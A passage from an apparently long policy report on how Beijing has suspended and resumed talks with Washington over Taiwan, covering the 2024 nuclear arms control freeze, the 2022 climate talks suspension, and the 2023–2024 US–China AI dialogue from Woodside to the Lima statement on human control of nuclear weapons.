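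Beijing left trade and economic talks off the list, and The Diplomat pointed out that these were arguably what China cared about most. On 26 August, three weeks after the countermeasures, China's securities regulator and finance ministry even signed a new agreement with the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies on American stock exchanges. The agreement's terms gave American inspectors full access to the audits of Chinese companies that trade in the United States. Washington had sought this for nearly 20 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. Beijing had a strong reason to sign, because those companies faced expulsion from US exchanges under a 2020 American law if the inspectors stayed locked out.

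High-level contact resumed that November, when Xi met Biden in Bali and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia. The working channels took much longer to reopen. On 15 November 2023, at Woodside in California, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the three military channels and cooperation on narcotics. The two countries' top generals spoke by video in December. Defence policy talks followed on 8 and 9 January 2024, and a new counternarcotics working group met in Beijing on 30 January. Naval officers discussed safety at sea in Honolulu in April. Theatre commanders did not speak until September, 25 months after Beijing cancelled their talks.

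Other disputes help explain the delay. The United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In March, Xi appointed a defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons. Beijing cited those sanctions when it refused a meeting of defence ministers that June. It dismissed Li in October, a few weeks before the Woodside summit.

Beijing, which had closed the narcotics talks over Pelosi's visit, reopened them partly in return for a concession unrelated to Taiwan. The day after the Woodside summit, Washington removed a Chinese police forensics institute from a trade blacklist. It had put the institute there in 2020 over abuses against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Cooperation on returning migrants was already weak before Pelosi's visit. In June 2024, a large charter flight took Chinese migrants home for the first time since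 2018.

China soon interrupted the restored military contacts again. In November 2024 its defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, at a conference in Laos, which Beijing blamed on American conduct over Taiwan. This was the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson (2024), *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Xi and Biden had reached their agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima just days before the refusal.

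### The arms control freeze of 2024

Arms control is the closest precedent for AI risk talks, since it also asks rivals to discuss dangerous technology that each would rather keep secret, and it has fared badly. In September 1992, two weeks after George H. W. Bush decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, Beijing said it would skip talks among the UN Security Council's five permanent members on limiting arms sales to the Middle East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*. China did attend wider multilateral talks on arms control in the region that same week, but it never returned to the five-member talks.

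The 2024 freeze affected talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation that had barely begun. American and Chinese officials held the first round in Washington on 6 November 2023, and the Americans wanted a second. On 17 July 2024 a China News Service reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about American complaints that China had declined. The complaints went back several weeks, so Beijing had probably decided well before it gave its reason in public.

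The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024) gives Beijing's full argument. Lin said that over "the past weeks and months" the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's protests, and had done things that severely undermined China's core interests and mutual trust. He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, so China had decided to hold off discussing a new round, and he held Washington fully responsible. China was ready to stay in touch on international arms control on the basis of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation, he added, but the United States first had to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions". Lin didn't name any step that would meet this demand, which left Beijing free to decide when Washington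 had done enough.

Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, counted four US approvals of arms sales to Taiwan between the first round and Lin's statement: $300 million and $75 million of military electronics, $300 million of spare parts for F-16s, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan. Beijing had other ways to respond. On 12 July it announced measures against six American military companies and five executives, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024* (2024).

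The Biden administration objected to China linking nuclear arms talks to US weapons sales to Taiwan. It wanted to keep the two issues separate, which it called "compartmentalization", and accused China of following Russia in refusing arms control while other disputes continued, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, doubted that Taiwan was the only cause. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024), he noted that Lin had complained of other American actions without specifying them. He thought these included tariffs, limits on technology and military activity near China, all part of a policy that treated China as a "strategic competitor". The November round had also disappointed both sides. The Americans had wanted to learn more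 about China's nuclear forces, but one senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would give up strategic competition.

An unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months later went no better. The leader of the Chinese team, Hu Side, had once run China's nuclear weapons laboratory and still advised the leadership. One longtime Chinese participant told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Others were less gloomy. Kulacki reports that a summary of the Chinese experts' opinions reached senior officials, and thinks these opinions very likely influenced the decision to stop.

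Lin's wording is the weaker evidence for this case, because "core interests" usually refers to Taiwan and the unspecified actions may also have concerned Taiwan. At the same briefing, Lin attacked American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chip sales to China, but he did not connect it with the arms control talks. The failed meetings are better evidence, because a government that expected little from a second round, and did not want to answer questions about its growing arsenal, would lose almost nothing by refusing one. Blaming Taiwan would also be easier than admitting this reluctance. The arms sales may have determined when Beijing refused, or may only have given it a public explanation.

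Beijing continued some nuclear diplomacy. That same month, Sun Xiaobo, who had led the Chinese side in Washington the previous November, addressed a meeting in Geneva on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Sun, 2024, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). As in 1992, Beijing attended larger talks while refusing smaller ones.

### Provocations that closed little

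In April 2023 Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, in California. China held three days of military drills and imposed sanctions on the two American institutions that had hosted Tsai. It did not announce that it was closing any more talks, and in May Wang Yi met Biden's national security adviser in Vienna. McCarthy had avoided the greater insult of going to Taipei, but Beijing also had fewer channels left to close because most of those it had shut in August 2022 were still shut.

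China held two more large drills around Taiwan in 2024, in May after Lai's inauguration and in October after one of his speeches. Beijing did not close any channels with Washington after either drill. The American and Chinese defence ministers met in Singapore a week after the first, and Biden and Xi met in Lima a month after the second. Both times Beijing was punishing Taipei for Taipei's own actions, so it had less reason to punish the Americans.

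Beijing's response to the arms package of December 2025 is harder to explain. The package was worth $11 billion, compared with just over $1 billion for the four approvals before the 2024 freeze. Beijing imposed sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten executives, then held another large drill. But it did not publish a list of suspended talks as it had in 2022, and Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead in May. The most likely explanation is that Beijing had more to lose this time, because it had a trade truce with Trump and a presidential visit to prepare. In July 2024 it was dealing with an outgoing Biden administration over talks it may not have wanted.

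### Which channels Beijing tends to close

The table lists the main closures. Each duration runs to the first comparable meeting or contact, though cooperation had not always fully recovered by then.

| Trigger | Channel | What Beijing did | Length of closure | How it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 sale, September 1992 | Five-power talks on arms for the Middle East | Refused to attend | Permanent | China did not return |
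| Visa for Lee Teng-hui, May 1995 | Defence minister's visit | Postponed | 18 months | After the two presidents met in October 1995 |
| Arms sales, autumn 2007 | Meeting on safety at sea | Refused | About 4 months | Meeting in Qingdao |
| Arms sales, October 2008 | Some military exchanges; talks on proliferation | Suspended | Nearly 5 months for military talks | Second visit by a Pentagon official |
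| Arms sales, January 2010 | Some military exchanges; Gates's visit | Postponed | Nearly a year for the visit | Days before Hu's state visit |
| Arms sales, September 2011 | Joint anti-piracy drill | Postponed | About a year | Defence ministers agreed in May 2012 to hold exercises |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Defence policy talks | Cancelled | 17 months | Woodside summit |
| Same | Meetings on safety at sea | Cancelled | 20 months | Woodside summit |
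| Same | Theatre commanders' talks | Cancelled | 25 months | Woodside summit |
| Same | Counternarcotics | Suspended | Nearly 18 months | Woodside summit and removal of a Chinese institute from a US blacklist |
| Same | Return of migrants | Suspended | Nearly 23 months | Charter flight in June 2024 |
| Same | Legal assistance; transnational crime | Suspended | No clear date | No public announcement of a full return |
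| Same | Climate talks | Suspended | About 3 months | Bali summit |
| Arms sales, 2023–24 | Second round of nuclear arms control talks | Held off | Open-ended | Beijing set conditions but no date |
| US conduct over Taiwan, November 2024 | Defence ministers' meeting | Declined | Nearly 10 months | Video call in September 2025, under Trump |

Beijing is most likely to close channels that are official, bilateral and concerned with security. It has often continued technical and humanitarian work, such as the search for missing servicemen, and it tends to keep attending multilateral meetings. It has not closed trade or finance talks in any of these episodes. Summits have often led to closed channels reopening, so the length of a closure may depend on when Beijing next wants a summit.

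It is harder to say which of these features matters most, because they overlap. Military channels concern security, but Washington has also tried hard to keep them open. The narcotics talks suggest that American demand plays some part, since they were not military and Washington badly wanted China's help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. But Washington also cares about its missing servicemen, and Beijing did not suspend that work in 2010.

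The table covers only nine episodes in more than thirty years, under three Chinese leaders, and seven of its fifteen rows date from a single day in 2022. This sample is too small to support a rule. The Gates visit and the arms control freeze also suggest that the stated reason may not be the real one, and outsiders cannot count the meetings that Beijing quietly chose not to schedule.

The AI dialogue is official, bilateral and largely about security, so it has most of the features that expose a channel to closure. But its main American advocate runs the Treasury, which may bring it closer to the economic talks that Beijing protects. The incident channel has a more worrying precedent in the meetings on safety at sea, which exist to stop accidents from turning into battles. Beijing has closed those meetings over Taiwan twice, in 2007 and 2022.

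## What happened to the climate talks

The climate talks were the first to reopen of the eight channels that Beijing closed over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. They are also the closest test of the argument for keeping AI talks separate from the dispute over Taiwan, because American officials had made the same argument about climate. According to the Associated Press's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022), the United States and China together produced nearly 40% of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. Both countries would suffer from a hotter planet. That shared danger did not prevent the suspension, though it may have helped shorten it.

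### From Tianjin to the suspension

In 2021 John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, tried to negotiate with China on emissions despite the two governments' many other disputes. On 1 September, while in Tianjin for climate talks, he spoke to Wang Yi by video. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. The readout does not mention Taiwan. Wang complained that Washington saw China as a threat and was trying to contain it, so by his reasoning a dispute over sanctions or chips could have undermined climate cooperation as easily as one over Taiwan.

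Kerry said he had replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). In the newspaper column *Climate crisis*, Shi wrote that Kerry was in an almost impossible position. Beijing saw climate as part of a grand bargain, and Biden would not make concessions in exchange for progress on climate.

Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow, COP26, with a joint statement on 10 November 2021. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), the two countries said they would set up a working group to meet regularly. China also said it intended to produce a national methane plan before the next conference, COP27, in November 2022. Methane has about 30 times the warming power of carbon dioxide over a century, and China emits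 more of it than any other country. The statement contained few other new commitments.

Nine months after Glasgow, the working group had not held an official meeting, though Kerry and Xie had met in Berlin in May 2022 and in Stockholm in June. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, an American think tank, had lobbied for the group and said its first meeting was probably due in September, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit*. The agenda was likely to include methane, clean electricity and action by cities.

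On 5 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry listed climate talks last among the channels it was suspending. According to Woodroofe in Dialogue Earth's *Roundtable*, Biden and Xi had personally endorsed their climate envoys' work about a week earlier. Kerry said that the suspension punished "the world, particularly the developing world", not the United States. Xie told China Daily (2022) that the United States was "fully responsible" and had itself punished the world by abandoning climate agreements and failing to deliver promised money. He said China would keep its own targets and stay in contact with the United States and others under the UN climate treaties.

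Good relations between the envoys were not enough to keep the talks open. Later that month, Kerry described Xie and himself as "solid friends" but said China's order to stop had come "from the highest level", according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*.

### The restart after Bali

Kerry and Xie stayed in touch informally. In October Kerry said that formal talks could resume only if Biden and Xi agreed, according to E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. When COP27 opened in Egypt in November, they met at least three times within a few days, as Bearak and Friedman (2022) reported in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*. Kerry insisted that the meetings were not negotiations.

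Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, 101 days after the suspension, and formal climate talks restarted in Egypt the same week. Xie called the talks "very constructive", according to AFP's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

Progress then slowed again, partly for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. Kerry had caught Covid at COP27. A month later Xie suffered what Kerry called "something of a stroke", which kept him from travelling abroad, according to Changemakr's *Climate Weekly*. The envoys held a virtual meeting in January 2023, the South China Morning Post reported, and in February the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. But in April Xie invited Kerry to China, even though Taiwan's president had met the Speaker of the House in California weeks earlier and Beijing had responded with military drills.

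Kerry was in Beijing from 16 to 19 July. He said he had come to "unstick what has been stuck for almost a year", but he left with no concrete results (Schonhardt, *Kerry's visit to China ends with no major agreements*, 2023). While he was there, Xi said in a speech that the pace of China's emissions cuts would "never be influenced by others" (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing 27 July 2023*, 2023).

The working group finally started that November, two years after the two governments promised it in Glasgow. Kerry and Xie negotiated for four days at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and the governments published the result on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), they agreed to "operationalize" the group, start technical cooperation on methane immediately, and cover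 all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide, in their 2035 climate targets. The group met in Washington on 8 and 9 May 2024 under two new envoys, John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*.

### What the freeze cost

The freeze had no visible effect on either country's emissions policy. Eleven days after the suspension, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy on a large scale. China kept its targets of peaking carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060. Its coal use approached a record that August, but heatwaves and drought had strained the power supply. Alex Hacbarth of E3G, a climate think tank, told Climate Home News that both countries had been acting outside the bilateral talks and would continue to. Belinda Schäpe,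 also of E3G, said in the Dialogue Earth discussion that the talks had achieved little since Glasgow.

The clearest loss was time. The working group was due to hold its first meeting in September 2022, but the decision to put it into operation came 14 months later.

China's methane plan was also a year late, but it is much less clear that Taiwan was to blame. Bloomberg's *China Has Plan to Curb Methane Emissions in Sign of Progress* reports that Xie said at COP27 that officials had finished a draft and were waiting for approval, so they had evidently not stopped work because of Pelosi. IGSD's *China Releases Methane Emissions Control Action Plan* (2023) explains that the environment ministry then had to agree the text with ten other ministries and agencies and get it past the State Council, China's cabinet. China also had technical reasons for caution. The Beijing analyst Chen Meian told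 Patel (2023), in *Q&A*, that the country had repeatedly missed earlier targets for capturing gas from coal mines.

Beijing published the plan on 7 November 2023, a week before the Sunnylands statement. Li Shuo, a climate analyst at the Asia Society, called its release "a goodwill gesture". If Beijing timed the release to coincide with improving relations, it may also have held the plan back while relations were bad.

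Either way, the delay probably had little effect on the atmosphere. The plan sets no numerical targets for cutting emissions. Its goal for using coal-mine gas by 2030 corresponds to about 10% of the methane from coal mining, or roughly 4% of China's total methane emissions. The plan might have been stronger if Chinese officials had discussed it with American specialists in 2022.

### Hostages or survivors

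Beijing may have suspended the climate talks to gain leverage, because Washington valued them. Biden's officials had made climate a priority and said publicly that they wanted to protect it from other disputes. Beijing left trade alone, and it gave up little by suspending the climate talks, since it could continue its own energy policy. Kerry's public appeals to resume the talks must have confirmed to Beijing that the Americans minded the suspension more than China did.

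However, the suspension looks more like a punishment, or a warning about the next visit, than hostage-taking, which usually comes with a demand. Washington could not undo Pelosi's visit, and neither government announced any American concession on Taiwan in exchange for the restart. Pelosi's successor did meet Taiwan's president in California rather than Taipei, but the missiles that China fired over the island in 2022 were surely a stronger reason for caution than the loss of climate talks.

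The climate talks can also be seen as partly durable. Contact between the envoys resumed within months and continued through the balloon incident, the California meeting and Xie's illness, but the joint work took another year to begin.

Beijing probably chose to suspend the climate talks because Washington valued them, and resumed them early because COP27 and a meeting between the two leaders made it awkward not to. Both events had begun or taken place by the time the talks restarted in November. Woodroofe had predicted that the conference would help, since it was "unfathomable" that the two largest emitters could be in the same room without being able to talk. Xie's eagerness to deny that China had hurt developing countries suggests that Beijing also worried about being blamed at the conference. The shared danger of climate change does not explain the timing, because it was as great in August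 as in November.

### How AI differs from climate

Greenhouse gases do their damage over decades, so the 101-day pause in talks made almost no difference to the climate, but an AI incident could unfold in hours. If, for illustration, the chance of an incident in which a call would matter were 5% a year, the chance of one happening during a three-month closure would be just over 1%. For a 25-month closure, like that of the theatre commanders' talks, it would be about 10%. Both figures would be higher if incidents are more likely in a crisis, which is when Beijing closes channels. The speed of AI incidents should make Beijing more reluctant to suspend AI talks than climate talks, but a government confident that nothing will go wrong this year may accept a 1% risk.

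AI can help steer drones and choose targets, so defence officials in both countries have their own reasons to welcome a pause in talks about it. Climate envoys faced much less opposition of this kind. Neither army needs the methane from coal mines, and the main rivalry in climate technology is commercial, over products such as solar panels.

AI is also far more secret than emissions. China stopped publishing its methane totals in 2014, but outsiders can still estimate them. According to Patel, one research group put methane from Chinese coal mines at almost double the official figure. Outsiders have no comparable way to estimate how often a company's unreleased models misbehave in tests. Because AI talks could supply information that is available nowhere else, the government that wants it loses more when talks stop, but the government that would have to provide it is relieved. China's refusal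 to continue nuclear arms control talks in 2024 suggests that, on balance, secrecy makes talks easier to suspend.

The United States and China can act alone on some subjects but not on others. Both kept cutting emissions, or planning to, without the other's help. Each government can also test its own companies' models and tighten security at its own laboratories, so exchanges about testing would be easy to suspend. But warnings require communication. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a system by accident, Beijing would have to tell Washington that it was an accident. In this respect, the incident channel is harder to give up than anything Kerry and Xie discussed.

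The climate talks also had the annual UN conference, which nearly every government attends. It gave Kerry and Xie a place to meet while they were not allowed to negotiate, and put them in front of poorer countries that wanted them to agree. No treaty obliges the United States and China to negotiate about AI every year. If Beijing suspended the AI dialogue, it might not restart until the two leaders next met. Apart from the incident channel, the AI dialogue therefore looks easier to suspend than the climate talks were, and probably slower to revive.

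### Climate contact under Trump

The United States has interrupted this cooperation too. Trump's first administration scrapped an earlier climate working group from Obama's presidency, according to Climate Home News. After returning to office in January 2025, Trump again withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, effective a year later. On 7 January 2026 he also announced that the United States would leave the underlying UN climate convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision.

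In May 2025, The Diplomat wrote that the United States' second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, its suspension of foreign aid and uncertainty over the Inflation Reduction Act's incentives had ended a decade of joint ambition. Neither government appears to have formally dissolved the working group. Kerry complained that China now enjoyed "newfound freedom from scrutiny", according to Chatham House's *John Kerry says US under Trump becoming denier, delayer and divider* (2025).

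China has continued climate talks with other partners. In June 2026 it hosted a ministerial climate meeting with the European Union and Canada, where its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said the process would not slow down "because of the absence of individual countries", according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). COP31 ended that November without a formal agreement. On 19 November Xi, Trump and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to produce more refined oil products, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

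Some unofficial contact remains. *Beyond political cycles* (Zhang 2026) reports that Stephen Orlins, who heads the National Committee on US–China Relations, told a conference in Shanghai in October 2026 that American and Chinese experts still agreed on much about climate. He also welcomed the new AI dialogue. But joint climate work between the governments has been stalled for nearly two years, about seven times as long as the formal freeze over Pelosi's visit. It stopped without any crisis over Taiwan.

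## AI talks from Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

The first official AI talks also lapsed without Beijing announcing that it had suspended them over Taiwan. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not meet again while Biden was in office. In the year after the leaders' agreement, China held two large drills around Taiwan and froze nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island. Yet Biden and Xi reached their one substantive agreement on AI in November 2024, three weeks after another arms sale.

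### What the leaders agreed at Woodside

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI. The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve safety "through U.S.-China government talks". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold talks on AI but never mentions AI's risks. Xi listed AI with trade and agriculture among the fields where the two countries had common interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

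The same meeting restored the three military channels that Beijing had cancelled after Pelosi's visit. Xi and Biden restated their positions on Taiwan. Xi told Biden to stop arming the island and called reunification "unstoppable". Biden asked for restraint in China's military activity and urged Xi to respect Taiwan's coming presidential election, according to End and Kemp (2023). Xi also complained about export controls, which Washington had tightened the month before. Beijing thus agreed to AI talks while pressing both of its main grievances, and the published accounts do not show that it made the talks conditional on either.

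Some people had expected much more. Days before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang) cited two unnamed sources as saying that the two leaders would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons, such as drones, and from the control of nuclear warheads. On the eve of the summit, Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* (2023) that a pledge would be a shock. He had heard only of a possible working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about technology controls.

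Bishop was right, and a ban on autonomous weapons was never very likely. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit, and American law arguably prevents a president from agreeing to one without Congress. The two sides also defined autonomous weapons differently. Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can shut it off once it is released. Almost no military wants to build such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would have covered almost no real systems. Washington preferred voluntary norms and had persuaded 45 other countries to endorse a declaration on the "responsible" military use of AI, but China did not endorse it. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said Beijing often objects to the word "responsible" as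 politically charged.

An actual ban would also have affected Taiwan's defences. Seven months after Woodside, Washington approved selling Taiwan drones and loitering munitions, the kind of weapons the reported pledge might have covered.

There was more evidence for the nuclear half of the newspaper's story. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI's role in the command of nuclear weapons. The leaders agreed on something close to that a year later. The newspaper's sources may have mistaken an American proposal for a deal.

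### One day in Geneva

Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Wang Yi and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in April 2024. The delegations met on 14 May, six days before Lai's inauguration and nine days before China began large drills around Taiwan. Both governments knew the inauguration date when they chose the week, but Beijing did not use it as a reason to delay the talks.

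Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

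American officials played down the Geneva meeting in advance. One told reporters that Washington wanted to exchange views on technical risks, but was not seeking a joint statement and would not negotiate over its "technology protection policies", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Commerce Department officials therefore attended without permission to negotiate over those policies, which were Beijing's main complaint.

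Afterwards each government published an account that included its own complaint, left out the other's, and did not mention Taiwan. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) records American concern about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". *China's readout*, Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese account, records a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* took "misuse" to mean things like surveillance and disinformation, which Beijing regards as its own business. The Chinese side also wanted the United Nations to lead on governing AI.

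*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four people who attended the talks, reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found loss of control a rather abstract worry, because Chinese companies were focused more on using AI in industry than on building systems that match humans at everything.

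Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, does not believe the Chinese were so uninterested or so unaware of the risks. He thinks China trails in the race to build such systems because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another course. The Biden administration officials named in the article give the American side, and Chinese delegates might describe the day differently. But the Chinese readout also complained about restrictions, which is consistent with what the article reports about chips.

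### Support for each other's UN resolutions

The two countries cooperated better at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, a non-binding text that the United States had drafted. China co-sponsored it along with more than 120 other countries, the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. American officials said they had negotiated "very hard" with China over the text. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

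Beijing confirmed the arms control freeze two weeks later, so the votes fit its habit of favouring large forums over bilateral talks. Neither resolution obliged anyone to disclose how a model had behaved in tests or to take a call about an accident. Still, the negotiators had to agree on a common text about AI, which the delegates in Geneva did not attempt.

### Why there was no second round

Beijing seems to have expected more meetings. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) presented Geneva as the start of a series. Wang and Sullivan met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August and agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting*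 (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. As of May 2026, Geneva was still the only official AI dialogue the two countries had held, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

The August meeting is evidence against Taiwan being the obstacle to AI talks. Wang told Sullivan to stop arming Taiwan but accepted another round on AI in the same talks. Taiwan was a plausible obstacle because Beijing had blamed arms sales for the arms control freeze six weeks before Sullivan arrived, but Beijing didn't use the meeting to extend that freeze to AI.

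The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department had run the nuclear talks, whereas Yang's regional department ran the AI talks. Beijing may therefore have seen AI as part of the general relationship rather than as arms control. But the phrase "at an appropriate time" left Beijing free to delay over Taiwan without saying so, and outsiders cannot rule out that it did.

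Technology controls are a more plausible obstacle to a second round. The Chinese delegates had raised them in Geneva, but Washington would not discuss them. Singer writes that the United States rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024. A Chinese official who wanted looser controls would have seen little point in going back for the same answer. However, Washington had announced before Geneva that it would not negotiate the controls, and Beijing still attended and agreed in August to a second round. The controls made another round less attractive to Beijing but evidently not unacceptable.

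According to Singer, the American delegation brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, and the Chinese delegation brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Asia Society faults both governments more heavily, describing the Geneva channel as the work of generalist diplomats and White House staff who had no institutions behind them that could both test advanced models and make decisions about them. The two accounts disagree about how expert the Americans were, but by either account the delegations were badly placed to compare technical methods, such as those for finding out whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang sincerely wanted some cooperation on AI, but that their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

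The American election of 5 November came ten weeks after Sullivan's visit. The theatre commanders' call, which Wang and Sullivan had agreed to during that visit, took place in September, so lack of time alone does not explain why the AI officials failed to meet. Beijing may not have wanted to start a technical conversation with people who might be gone by January, however. After Trump won, Sullivan urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but by his account they "didn't seem particularly interested".

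Beijing was most likely in no hurry to hold a second round, partly because Washington would not discuss chips, and Trump's victory then removed the American officials who wanted one. Taiwan may have added to the delay, but these reasons would be enough to explain it.

Beijing publicly froze the nuclear arms control talks over Taiwan but agreed to continue the AI talks. Even so, neither got beyond a single meeting under Biden.

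### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the same words. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. Both readouts also say that military AI calls for care about potential risks and a "prudent and responsible" approach, although Beijing had disliked the word "responsible" a year earlier.

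The statement is a political commitment by the two leaders, not a treaty. Each government put it in its own readout, with no signed text, and "affirmed the need" is weaker than a promise to act. Either government would be embarrassed if it were caught handing a launch decision to a machine, but as far as is known, the statement did not require either to change anything. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the agreement did not arise from a fear that either country was about to give AI such control.

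Joe Wang, a former State Department official, had said in 2023 that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from nuclear launches. Yet the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explained why in an essay published as *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) and also carried by Arab News. The Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risks. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would visibly break with Moscow by agreeing to it with Washington. If Sullivan's "more than a year" is exact, the negotiation had begun by the Woodside meeting, which would also explain the premature newspaper report.

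Other countries had found the subject difficult too. In an early version of its declaration on military AI, the United States included a promise it had made with Britain and France to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". It removed the promise from the final version because some governments balked, according to Breaking Defense.

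The Lima sentence is narrower than that older formula. The three Western governments had covered the decision, what informs it and what carries it out, while Biden and Xi covered only the decision. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data, reports with 95% confidence that missiles are on their way, and recommends a response. The president has six minutes and no other source of information, and orders a launch. This would not break the Lima understanding, because a human made the decision, even though the AI system all but determined the outcome. Militaries have the most reason to use AI for this kind of early warning and decision support, because they have too much data and too little time.

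The sentence also includes no provision for verification. Checking whether a general or a program drew up a president's list of options would mean examining the command systems that each country guards most closely, and neither leader offered that. The sentence is closer to a shared statement of principle than to arms control. It still has some use, because later negotiators can try to extend the agreed wording to early warning. Without it, they would have had to argue first about whether the subject belonged on the agenda.

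### An agreement three weeks after an arms sale

The dates do not fit a policy of strict linkage, under which Beijing would refuse to make progress on any security subject until Washington changed its conduct over Taiwan.

| Date | AI | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Leaders agree at Woodside to hold talks | Xi tells Biden to stop arming the island |
| April 2024 | Foreign ministers agree to meet in Geneva | Congress approves $2 billion in military financing |
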